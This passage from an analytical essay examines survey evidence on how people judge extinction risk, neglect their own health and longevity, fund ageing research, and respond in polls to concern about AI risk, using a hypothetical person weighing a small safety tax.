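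Scope insensitivity matters most where self-interest no longer gives people a reason to act. Someone who overcame every form of self-neglect would take their pills, insure their house and support the tax, but would still keep the dollar. They would give it away only if they also cared about millions of strangers roughly in proportion to how many there are.

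## How people judge human extinction

The argument's fourth premise is that Ruth knows how much her survival is worth to her, that the risk is not negligible, and that she can reduce it enough to justify what she would give up. Psychologists have asked the public about most of these points, but usually about human extinction in general rather than extinction from AI.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of surveys, with five online studies run between July 2022 and March 2024, four in the United States and one in China. The American participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and may not be typical of the country. The Chinese sample had only 143 people after 59 others failed an attention check.

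### How likely people think extinction is

Between 66% and 70% of respondents said that human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said neither. So many may have said neither, even if they were thinking of their own lives, because most of them would die within the 100 years anyway. Respondents' strongest reasons for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

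The median American respondent put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%, though the difference could be due to chance. In both countries, about three-quarters of respondents put the risk at 1% or more. Spread evenly over the century, 5% is about a 1-in-2,000 risk each year, roughly four times an American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

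People may not mean the figure literally. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100, and their median answer was also 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

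This matters for the $3 tax because removing a 5% risk would be worth $500,000 to Ruth, but at the same rate, removing a 1-in-15-million risk would be worth only 67 cents. Both ways of asking influence the answer, since asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers and listing rare events encourages tiny ones. Many people who say 5% may mean only that extinction is possible but unlikely. If so, they have no definite estimate of the risk for their behaviour to contradict.

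Answers to other questions vary even more. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. But nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans surveyed by Matthew Billet and colleagues thought the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Billet's team sought out people of different religions, so the national proportion may differ.

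People who expect the world to end also do not necessarily expect humans to go extinct. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to expect a divine force to end the world, and that many saw this as a step towards something better. People who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme measures, including martial law, against dangers such as nuclear war and unregulated AI, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing. The survey can't show that the beliefs caused these attitudes, but a person who thinks God will end the world could reasonably doubt that spending on safety would prevent it.

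Most people who say that extinction is fairly likely probably aren't thinking of AI. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% AI. In a YouGov poll a year earlier, which listed AI as an option, about 17% picked it. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI without a prompt, or may worry that naming it would make them look silly.

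### Who people think could prevent it

In Coleman and colleagues' first American study, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In a later study, 67% agreed with the stronger claim that society could *meaningfully* reduce the risk this century. Another 251 Americans rated how much different groups could do if they wanted to, from 1 (nothing) to 7 (a large amount).

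| Who could reduce the risk | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Governments | 5.8 |
| For-profit companies | 4.9 |
| Social movements | 4.0 |
| Non-profit organisations | 3.9 |
| Influential individuals | 3.9 |
| Typical individual citizens | 3.0 |

Respondents thought that ordinary citizens could do the least, which fits the earlier calculations. If Ruth agrees with them, she believes that somebody could reduce the risk but doubts that she could. The fourth premise then fails without any ignorance on her part, because she can't know that her contribution is worthwhile if it isn't.

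Even a rating of 3 is high for someone whose dollar lowers the risk by one in a trillion. Respondents may have been thinking of what citizens could achieve together, for example by voting.

People also seem to think the world already spends a lot on preventing extinction. The median American guessed that 2% of global income goes towards reducing extinction risks, and thought that 11% should. Two percent is more than $2 trillion a year, roughly what the world spends on its armed forces. That guess might be defensible if it includes all spending on climate change, but AI safety receives only a tiny fraction of that amount. People who believe governments are already spending trillions have less reason to demand action.

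The 11% is close to the 8.1% of GDP that a selfish society should spend on average in Jones's model, though his figure covers AI alone. But the respondents weren't actually paying, and Caplan's theory of voters predicts that this makes people more generous.

### Why preventing extinction isn't the top priority

In the first study, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when a different group ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Respondents disagreed more about where to rank extinction risk than about where to rank any other issue.

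Coleman and colleagues also asked respondents how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of American and 64% of Chinese respondents gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they didn't consider extinction likely enough to make preventing it the top priority.

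Some of these answers contradict each other. In the same group of 185 people, 63% called extinction the highest priority and 71% had a threshold above their estimate, so at least a third must have done both.

The threshold is also hard to interpret, because priorities should depend on what money can achieve as well as on the size of the risk. It would be worth spending $1 billion to remove a 0.1% risk, but not worth spending anything on a 30% risk that nobody can reduce. The $3 tax could also be worth paying even if healthcare mattered more.

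Two experiments tested whether people would change their priorities if they thought about the numbers differently. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants were first asked to imagine a danger that could kill everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely that danger would have to be before reducing it became society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a danger that could kill everyone on Earth. The other half answered only the question about Earth.

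The comparison was meant to counter scope insensitivity. Someone who chose a threshold of 40% for the city and lowered it in proportion to the number of lives at stake would choose 0.005% for the world, which has about 8,000 times as many people. The actual effect was much smaller, but the median threshold for extinction among those who had first considered the city was still less than half that of the others, at 9.5% compared with 20%.

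Everyone then weighed reducing extinction risks against each of five current problems, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current problem) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction). Those who had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance, so halving the threshold had no clear effect on their priorities.

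In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. One exercise involved a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared. Most participants learned the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems. The experimenters told them to use it in the rest of the survey.

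The lesson didn't change people's thresholds or their priorities, which averaged −0.69 among those who took it and −0.68 among those who didn't. But it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. As a result, 77% of those who took the lesson gave a threshold above their own estimate, compared with 61% of the others, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and not depend much on their stated beliefs about the risk. They add that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. Some people may think that those suffering now should come first, a possibility neither experiment addressed.

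However, people's priorities can't be completely fixed, because the untreated groups in the two experiments averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on the same scale, a gap about 12 times as large as the effect of thinking about the city. The order and wording of the questions differed between the experiments, which may have mattered more than either intervention. Neither experiment gave people a chance to donate or contact a politician, so the lesson might still have changed what some of them would do.

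### Is killing everyone much worse than killing most people?

The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes Parfit's thought experiment about how bad extinction would be. The original version compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from living. He expected most people to disagree.

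*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dying, and everyone dying. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Only 23% of the British participants chose the last two, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants saw versions with different details, and the researchers repeated the test in the United States.

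| Version of the question | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term future. That would explain why the percentage rises when the victims are zebras, when people are sterilised rather than killed, or when the question mentions the future. The evidence is weakest for sterilisation, because the increase among Americans could be due to chance.

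A strict egoist would give the same answer to the original question as the majority. If Ruth is as likely to die as anyone else, the smaller catastrophe raises her chance of dying from zero to 80%, and extinction adds another 20 percentage points. For her, the first difference is four times as large as the second. An altruist who counts only people alive today would agree, since the smaller catastrophe kills about 6.4 billion people and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. So the majority's answer doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction, and it gives them no reason to reject the $3 tax.

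The test also does not separate fear for oneself from sympathy for others. When the victims are zebras, respondents have no human victims to feel sorry for and are not in danger themselves. Either change could make them pay more attention to the survival of the species.

There is some evidence that people value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small population that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that dies out sooner. Someone with that preference cares about more than the number of happy lives.

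Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the original question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This belief may have motivated them to work on the problem, but they may also have picked it up after getting involved, since the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups devoted to existential risk.

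Another reason for caution about stated priorities is that they differed between two parts of the research. In the earlier part, 183 Americans rated funding to prevent extinction as more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and healthcare, at 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. In Coleman and colleagues' later ranking, education and healthcare came well ahead of preventing extinction.

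### Dividing money among several dangers

A government that took extinction seriously would still have to decide which dangers to spend money on. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) attributes the difficulty to humanity's need to survive every danger, since surviving an asteroid is of little use if a pandemic then kills everyone. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

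Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The second project seems far better, because it adds 40 percentage points instead of five. But the first is the better choice:

9% × 40% = 3.6%, while 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

The first project more than doubles the chance of surviving one danger, so it also more than doubles the chance of surviving both. The second project exactly doubles the chance of surviving both.

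To find the best way to divide a budget among dangers, let s be the current chance of surviving a danger and a the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. Money does the most good where s/a is lowest, because survival is unlikely or money is very effective there. Spending on that danger raises the chance of surviving it, and so raises its ratio. Once its ratio equals the next-lowest one, the two dangers should share what is left.

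In the example, suppose that each project would use the whole budget, and that spending a fraction of the budget on a project buys the same fraction of its improvement. The ratios are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1. The best plan is to spend 60% of the budget on the first danger and 40% on the second, which brings both ratios to 1.4. The chances of survival become 7% and 56%, for an overall chance of 3.92%, which is higher than either project would achieve alone.

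Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three possible disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. They sensibly gave more to disasters that money could do more to prevent. But they paid too little attention to the chances of survival, and on average they divided the money too evenly.

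Describing the same problems in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster didn't help. Nor did telling people how many times larger that chance would become if they spent everything on preventing one disaster. This number seems to have confused many people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a test question, compared with about a third of those who saw the other versions. Elga and colleagues recommend showing policymakers complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to combine the probabilities.

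The mistake may matter less in practice than in the experiment, which used survival chances from 1% to 99%. If Ruth gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving pandemics, raising either by one percentage point improves the overall chance of survival by almost the same factor, 1.0105 for AI and 1.0101 for pandemics. Multiplying instead of adding makes a large difference only to someone who thinks at least one of the disasters is quite likely.

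Dividing money evenly can also make more sense in practice than it did in the experiment. Elga and colleagues assumed that the last dollar spent on a danger does as much good as the first, which they acknowledge is usually unrealistic. If a government takes the cheapest precautions first, it has good reason to spend something on each danger. In any case, a tendency to divide a safety budget badly can't explain why people don't ask for a larger one.

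Participants in that study received $3 whatever they chose. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave 157 people a chance to win or lose small amounts of real money. In each of 100 rounds, players chose between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning 1p, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction". After extinction, players could win nothing more, and some also lost everything they had already won.

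For players who could keep their winnings, the risky lottery paid 4.25p more per round on average than the safe option, but it carried a 5% chance of losing all future winnings. The risk was therefore worth taking only once expected future winnings fell below 85p (5% of 85p is 4.25p), which happens after round 56. Players took more risks towards the end, but by round 50 they were already choosing the risky lottery about 47% of the time.

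Players who could lose everything were much more careful. By round 50, they chose the risky lottery only about 10% of the time, and their choices were close to the best strategy, which is to gamble early and become more cautious as winnings build up. People can respond sensibly to a small chance of losing everything when they know the odds and have practised. But these players could avoid the danger completely by choosing the safe lottery, whereas Ruth can't protect herself from AI by refusing to use it.

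## Life extension and health: when the benefit is one's own

People who neglect their own health, as Ruth does when she skips her pills, can't be leaving the job to others.

### Free pills after a heart attack

*Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction* (Choudhry, Avorn and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people take life-saving medicine when it is free. The study followed 5,855 Americans under 65 who had recently left hospital after a heart attack. Their insurer normally charged them about $51 a month for three kinds of drug that help to prevent another attack: statins, beta-blockers, and drugs that relax the blood vessels. The researchers chose about half of the patients' employers at random, and the insurer stopped charging people on those employers' plans for the drugs. Patients in both groups got letters and phone calls about the importance of taking them.

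| | Usual charges | Free drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of days with a supply of the drugs | 39% | 44% |
| Patients with a supply of each drug on at least 80% of days | 9% | 12% |

Making the drugs free therefore closed only about five percentage points of the 61-point gap between the patients' usual behaviour and a full supply. An insurance plan that cut the monthly charge for statins from $24.18 to $0.60 raised adherence by a similarly small 3.1%, according to *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy*.

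The table makes patients look more careless than they were, because a patient whose doctor didn't prescribe one of the drugs counted as having no supply of it. Among patients who collected all three at least once, the averages were 63% with the usual charges and 67% without. But the figures come from pharmacy claims, so they also count pills that patients collected and never swallowed.

The drugs were worth taking. Patients who got them free had fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar emergencies, at 11.0 first events per 100 patients a year compared with 12.8 in the other group. The difference was smaller, and could be due to chance, on the trial's main measure, which also counted operations to open or bypass blocked arteries.

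The three drugs cost about $613 a year at the usual charges. If a life is worth $10 million, the drugs are worth buying as long as they lower the yearly risk of death by 6 in 100,000. Patients who paid the usual charges had about a 2% chance each year of dying in hospital from heart disease or a stroke, so the drugs had to remove only about a three-hundredth of that risk to be worth their price.

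When the drugs are free, a strict egoist needs a reason other than cost to refuse them. If taking them every day removed a tenth of the 2% risk, that would be worth $20,000 a year, or $55 a day. Someone whose muscles ache all day on statins might reasonably forgo that benefit, and so might someone who doubts that the drugs work. Forgetfulness isn't such a reason, because a strict egoist with a bad memory would buy a pill box or set an alarm.

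Insurance records don't include patients' reasons, so the trial can't separate those who refused from those who forgot. Choudhry and colleagues mention patients' knowledge and attitudes, complicated instructions, and difficulty getting the medicine as possible reasons. The problem also exists outside American insurance. Nordenskjöld, Qvarnström and colleagues (2025) followed more than 116,000 heart-attack patients in Sweden, and in *Adherence to secondary preventive treatment following myocardial infarction* they also describe stopping or skipping these drugs as common.

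### Smoking and exercise

The richest 1% of Americans live 10 to 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. BBC Science Focus' *Why billionaires could reverse ageing for everyone* attributes this gap to less stress and better healthcare, and to habits that far more people than billionaires can adopt, such as not smoking, eating better and exercising more.

Lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average. Spread over 50 years at a pack a day, that is roughly 14 minutes of life per cigarette. If 40 years of life are worth $10 million, 14 minutes are worth nearly $7, so the life lost per pack is worth well over $100. A strict egoist could still smoke if they enjoyed it enough, or cared little about their last ten years. But in a 2015 US government survey, 68% of adult smokers said they wanted to stop, and only about 7% had managed it in the past year. Addiction and present bias explain this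 better than a considered preference for cigarettes does.

Exercise takes time, which makes it easier to refuse. Walking briskly for 150 minutes a week, the World Health Organization's recommended minimum, adds up to about 325 waking days over 40 years. Someone who hates every minute of it gets that time back if it adds about 11 months to their life. Observational studies usually find a gain of a few years, though they may exaggerate it because healthy people find it easier to exercise. Nearly a third of the world's adults do less than the minimum. Some of them have physically hard lives or nowhere safe to walk, and some would rather have an hour on the sofa now than several more hours at 85.

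Few people, then, are strict egoists about their health. If many won't take a free pill to avoid a second heart attack, it is less surprising that they do nothing about a danger they have never experienced. But people who accept emergency treatment and then neglect their pills do want to live, even though they don't keep up the daily effort. Two-thirds of the patients in the trial had had an artery reopened during the first hospital stay, and the average patient ran up about $70,000 in medical bills during the follow-up, almost all paid by the insurer.

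### Cryonics

Hardly anyone buys cryonics. At the end of 2021, Alcor, one of the two best-known American providers, had 189 people in storage and 1,397 members who had completed the legal and financial arrangements. It has since passed 1,500 members, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*. The other provider, the Cryonics Institute, has about 2,000. Together they have roughly one member for every 100,000 Americans, and some of those members live abroad.

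According to *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*, Alcor charges $220,000 to preserve a whole body or $80,000 for the head alone. The Cryonics Institute charges $28,000 to $45,000 for a whole body, but a team to stand by at the deathbed costs another $60,000 or more. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* warns that such prices are minimums, and that going without a standby team risks long delays and more damage to the body.

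Most of the money can come from life insurance, so the buyer pays in instalments. Alcor's yearly dues are $15 times the member's age on joining, which is $675 for Ruth at 45. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* notes that insurance premiums can easily exceed $100 a month. If Ruth's premium is $100 a month and she lives to 85, she spends $1,875 a year including dues, or $75,000 in all. Suppose she values a second life as much as the rest of her present one, at $10 million. Cryonics is then worth buying if it has at least a 0.75% chance of working. If her insurance costs $300 a month, the chance has to be at least 1.7%.

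The answer also depends on how much she cares about the distant future.

| Ruth's assumptions, with insurance at $100 a month | Lowest chance of revival worth paying for |
|---|---|
| Later years count as much as earlier ones | 0.75% |
| She discounts by 3% a year until she dies, but not while frozen | 1.4% |
| She discounts by 3% a year throughout, and spends 100 years frozen | 27% |
| No discounting, and the second life lasts 1,400 years instead of 40 | 0.02% |

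Nobody has revived a frozen person, so buyers have to guess the chance that it will work. Ruth's brain would have to survive the freezing in good enough condition, the organisation would have to last, someone would have to invent a way to revive her, and someone would have to want to use it. If each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 6% and cryonics is a bargain. If each has a 20% chance, the overall chance is 0.16%, and cryonics isn't worth the price to her in most rows of the table.

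The organisation's survival is perhaps the easiest of these to check. Both providers have operated for more than four decades. Alcor's fund for long-term care held $17.3 million in 2022, or about $70,000 for each of its 248 patients. If the fund earned 2% a year above inflation, Alcor could spend about $1,400 a year on each patient without shrinking it.

Many people refuse cryonics because they doubt it works, and a strict egoist could share that doubt. Others don't want to wake up among strangers, in a world they might hate, after everyone they love has died, so they value a second life at much less than $10 million. Some would rather leave the insurance money to their children, which is a partial altruist's reason. Others find the idea creepy or fear what their relatives would say. The small membership is therefore weak evidence of how much people want to live. The heart-attack patients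 are better evidence of self-neglect, because their drugs have passed clinical trials.

### What slower ageing is worth

Research into ageing, like AI safety, is a public good.

Murphy and Topel (2006) estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* that the rise in life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million to the typical American in 2000, and that cutting deaths from cancer by even 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion.

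*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) applied the same approach to ageing and compared three kinds of improvement. In the first, named after the Struldbruggs of *Gulliver's Travels*, people live longer but their health declines as fast as it does now. In the second, named after Peter Pan, ageing slows down, so people live longer and stay healthy longer. In the third, named after Dorian Gray, people die at the same age as now but are healthier until then. The table shows what one extra year is worth to a person of each age. In the last column, the extra year is a year of healthy life in place of a year of illness.

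| Age | Longer life, health declining as now | Slower ageing | Better health, same length of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $141,500 | $262,600 | $328,500 |
| 40 | $199,400 | $333,900 | $429,700 |
| 60 | $257,700 | $378,500 | $536,900 |
| 80 | $288,100 | $380,200 | $653,800 |

Older people value each improvement more, mainly because they are more likely to reach the ages at which it helps.

Scott and colleagues add up the middle column over everyone and find that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, of which $29.7 trillion goes to people already alive. Ten years would be worth $367 trillion. An earlier study by other researchers had valued 2.2 extra years at only $7.1 trillion. Much of the gap arises because the earlier study left out everyone under 51 and valued life and the future differently. With those differences removed, Scott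 and colleagues' figure for two years is $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to the earlier study's assumption that ageing would slow gradually, not at once.

As with AI risk, these figures measure the value of success but not the chance that funding would achieve it. *The Economics of Longevity* (Breen, 2026) describes a survey in which most experts thought that reversing ageing by five years would take between $1 billion and $50 billion of funding, and only 8% thought it would take more. Raising $50 billion would cost about $147 per American. Scott and colleagues' figures imply that five years of slower ageing is worth more than $400,000 to the average living American, so a selfish population should approve a tax to raise that sum even if the research had only a 1% chance of success.

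### Who pays for the research

The US government spends very little on the basic biology of ageing. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most federal medical research, has a budget of about $48.7 billion. Its Division of Aging Biology gets $346 million, according to A4LI's *Realigning for Impact* (2026), a paper by a group that campaigns for more such research. That is 0.7% of the total, or about a dollar per American per year. The whole National Institute on Aging got $4.4 billion in 2024, but most of that went to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias.

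A4LI admits that $346 million is an underestimate, because cancer and heart researchers also study ageing and the government files their work under those diseases. Nobody knows the true total, but A4LI thinks it is still under a tenth of the budget. It wants the division itself to get $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion a year.

Grzesiak, Kern‐Libera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The longevity dividend* that Britain's spending on research to improve ageing equals 0.049% of what ageing costs the country each year. They contrast this with heart disease, where research gets about 10% of spending. Several of them work for a company that develops drugs for ageing. The comparison is also loose, because the first percentage is a share of all the costs of ageing, while the second is a share only of what is spent on one disease.

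Private investment in longevity has grown quickly. In 2013, Fight Aging!'s *For How Long Can a Desirable Goal Remain Cheap* said that a billion-dollar plan to rejuvenate old mice was attracting only a few million dollars a year, though a dozen billionaires could easily have funded it together. Longevity companies raised about $3.74 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, according to Longevity.Technology's *Longevity biotech investment 2026*. That quarterly total is more than ten times what the Division of Aging Biology spends in a year.

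Some of the money for life extension research comes from people with a personal interest in the results. The journalist Amy Dockser Marcus reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into starting Retro Biosciences, which works on rejuvenating cells. In January 2025 the company was raising another $1 billion to test three drugs, including one for Alzheimer's disease, and Altman was again among the investors (Fortune, 2025).

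### The old, the young and the very rich

Most of the several thousand billionaires still fund little or no longevity research. Jeff Bezos reportedly helped to fund Altos Labs, which started with $3 billion. Even if he had provided all of it, it would have been about 1% of his wealth, according to BBC Science Focus. Elon Musk has no longevity investments and says that society would stagnate if people lived too long.

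As Fight Aging! observed, old people have money but little time to wait. Young people have time, but they have less money and find old age easy to ignore.

The figures for slower ageing apply only if it begins immediately. The next table shows what a treatment would be worth if it were 20 years away. Each value is the chance of living that long, based on the death rates that Scott and colleagues use, multiplied by what the treatment would be worth at that later age. The calculation uses the same treatment value at 100 as at 80, and ignores interest.

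| Age now | Worth if available now | Chance of living 20 more years | Worth if 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $262,600 | 99% | $330,000 |
| 40 | $333,900 | 93% | $350,000 |
| 60 | $378,500 | 58% | $220,000 |
| 80 | $380,200 | 2% | $9,000 |

An 80-year-old has the most to gain from an anti-aging treatment available today, but almost nothing from one that arrives in 20 years. The delay is a good reason for a selfish old person not to pay for research, but not for a 20-year-old or a 40-year-old. A reader of the Fight Aging! post naturally concluded that the most promising funders are very rich, middle-aged people.

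Ordinary people of any age have the usual reason not to donate, which is that almost all of the benefit would go to others. Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, might slow ageing. A trial to find out would cost $45 million to $70 million, according to BBC Science Focus, but nobody has paid for it. If a $70 million trial had a 1% chance of leading to one more year of life for everyone, a dollar towards it would be worth about $4,200 to all living Americans combined, but only a two-hundredth of a cent to Ruth.

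Only a small number of people are rich enough to have a selfish reason to fund such a trial alone. BBC Science Focus mentions surveys in which very wealthy people said they would give almost half their money for ten more healthy years. If Bezos would give half of his $270 billion, each year is worth $13.5 billion to him, and it is worth his paying for the trial himself if it has just over a 0.5% chance of giving him one. But someone with $1 billion would value a year at $50 million, so even a certain extra year wouldn't justify paying the whole $70 million.

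Even they may prefer to skip the trial and take the drug. Altman already takes metformin. He could use a trial's results to decide whether to carry on, but he doesn't have to wait for them to get any benefit there may be. Nobody would make much money from a successful trial either, because metformin costs pennies a pill. Investors can profit from Retro's research, though, because a company with a patent on a new drug can charge everyone who uses it. BBC Science Focus estimates that $1 billion would pay for 10 to 20 trials of drugs like metformin.

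The rich may also have less calculated reasons. Readers of the 2013 Fight Aging! post suggested religion, social stigma, ignorance and complacency. Some of the rich may doubt that the science will work in time, as most researchers then did.

### Whether people want much longer lives

Many people say they don't want to live far beyond the normal lifespan, and a billionaire who feels this way has no selfish reason to pay for life extension. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want medical treatment that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. About two-thirds thought most other people would want it.

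The answers change when respondents can assume good health. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Yoni Donner and colleagues found that most people wanted to live to at least 120 if they could be sure of staying mentally and physically well. People who picture extra decades in a nursing home have good reason to refuse them. Grzesiak and colleagues call such an outcome the "Tithonus error", after a man in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth. They think it used to seem unlikely, but modern medicine has made it more likely because it often keeps people alive without making them well.

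Good health also ranks above a longer life in Scott and colleagues' figures, but not everyone has those priorities. Walter Donway, a healthy 78-year-old writing for Econlib, expects to live another ten years and would rather researchers lengthened his life than kept the population fit for work. He suspects that governments prefer healthier lives to longer ones because pensions are expensive.

People also commit to nothing when they say whether they want to live to 120. Someone who says no at 30 may feel differently at 89, and people who do want to live that long may still not take even simple steps for their health, such as walking.

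### What low spending reveals

One argument is that people must be fairly indifferent to dying of old age, because they spend very little on ageing research and would spend more if they cared much. The same reasoning would imply that people who spend nothing on AI safety don't much mind the prospect of extinction.

Defenders of the public reply that most spending against ageing is labelled as something else. Cancer, heart disease and dementia are mainly diseases of old age, and A4LI reckons that more than half of the National Institutes of Health budget goes to diseases that ageing drives. Campaigns against smoking and air pollution slow the damage that builds up in people's bodies, although nobody presents them as treatments for ageing. Grzesiak and colleagues think that semaglutide and similar drugs, which doctors first prescribed for diabetes and then for obesity, may also slow some of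 the processes of ageing, but warn that they may speed up others, such as the loss of muscle.

That reply shows that people care about the illnesses of old age, but it is weaker evidence that they want to live much longer than people do now. Curing every cancer would add only two or three years to life expectancy, because people who escaped cancer would soon die of something else. A society that wanted its members to reach 130 would spend more of its money on tackling the causes that the diseases of old age share.

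Government budgets are a poor guide to what the public wants, so spending on ageing can't show how much people mind growing old. In a study cited by A4LI, the best predictor of how the National Institutes of Health divided its money among diseases in 2019 was how it had divided the money in 2008. Once the researchers allowed for that, the amount of death and disability each disease caused made no significant difference.

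Individual purchases are more informative, but people can't yet buy a treatment for ageing that works. No drug has been through a clinical trial designed to test whether it meaningfully slows ageing in humans. People do buy things that might help. Breen mentions a $200 billion industry that sells unproven supplements, which is hundreds of times the size of the Division of Aging Biology's budget. Not everyone who takes vitamins hopes to live longer, but indifferent people wouldn't spend so much. They buy supplements for themselves and give almost nothing to research that would help everyone, as we would expect if they were free riding.

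Those who think people do care about ageing expect most people to pay eagerly for a proven treatment and to vote for subsidies so that others can have it too. That prediction is plausible for a single injection. But if the treatment is a daily pill that people have to take for 40 years without feeling any different, the behaviour of the heart-attack patients suggests that many will buy it and then not take it.

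## Concern about AI risk compared with action

By autumn 2026, most Americans said in polls that AI worried them, and some of the people who build it were warning that it might kill everyone. Much less is known about how often that worry leads people to act.

### What people say

The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, cited in SmarterArticles' anonymous blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Three months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73%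 of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

People can be very concerned about something they think unlikely, so the 73% is compatible with the 27%. Ruth, with her 5%, might count towards the 73% but not the 27%. The 53% is harder to reconcile with the 27%, since both questions asked about likelihood. The wording differed, and one poll surveyed only registered voters, but neither number is a reliable count of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

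Answers about policy are more consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Some 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. People can support these measures without fearing extinction. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

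Concern has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Since then, the share has risen to 61% among liberals but stayed about the same among conservatives, at 44%. The danger is the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Perhaps they follow different news, or perhaps people adopt opinions popular among their political friends, as Caplan would expect when a mistaken belief doesn't harm the believer.

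*The Argument*'s poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. While 27% of voters thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters thought so and didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought it likely, compared with one in 18 among everybody else. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on how people ranked AI.

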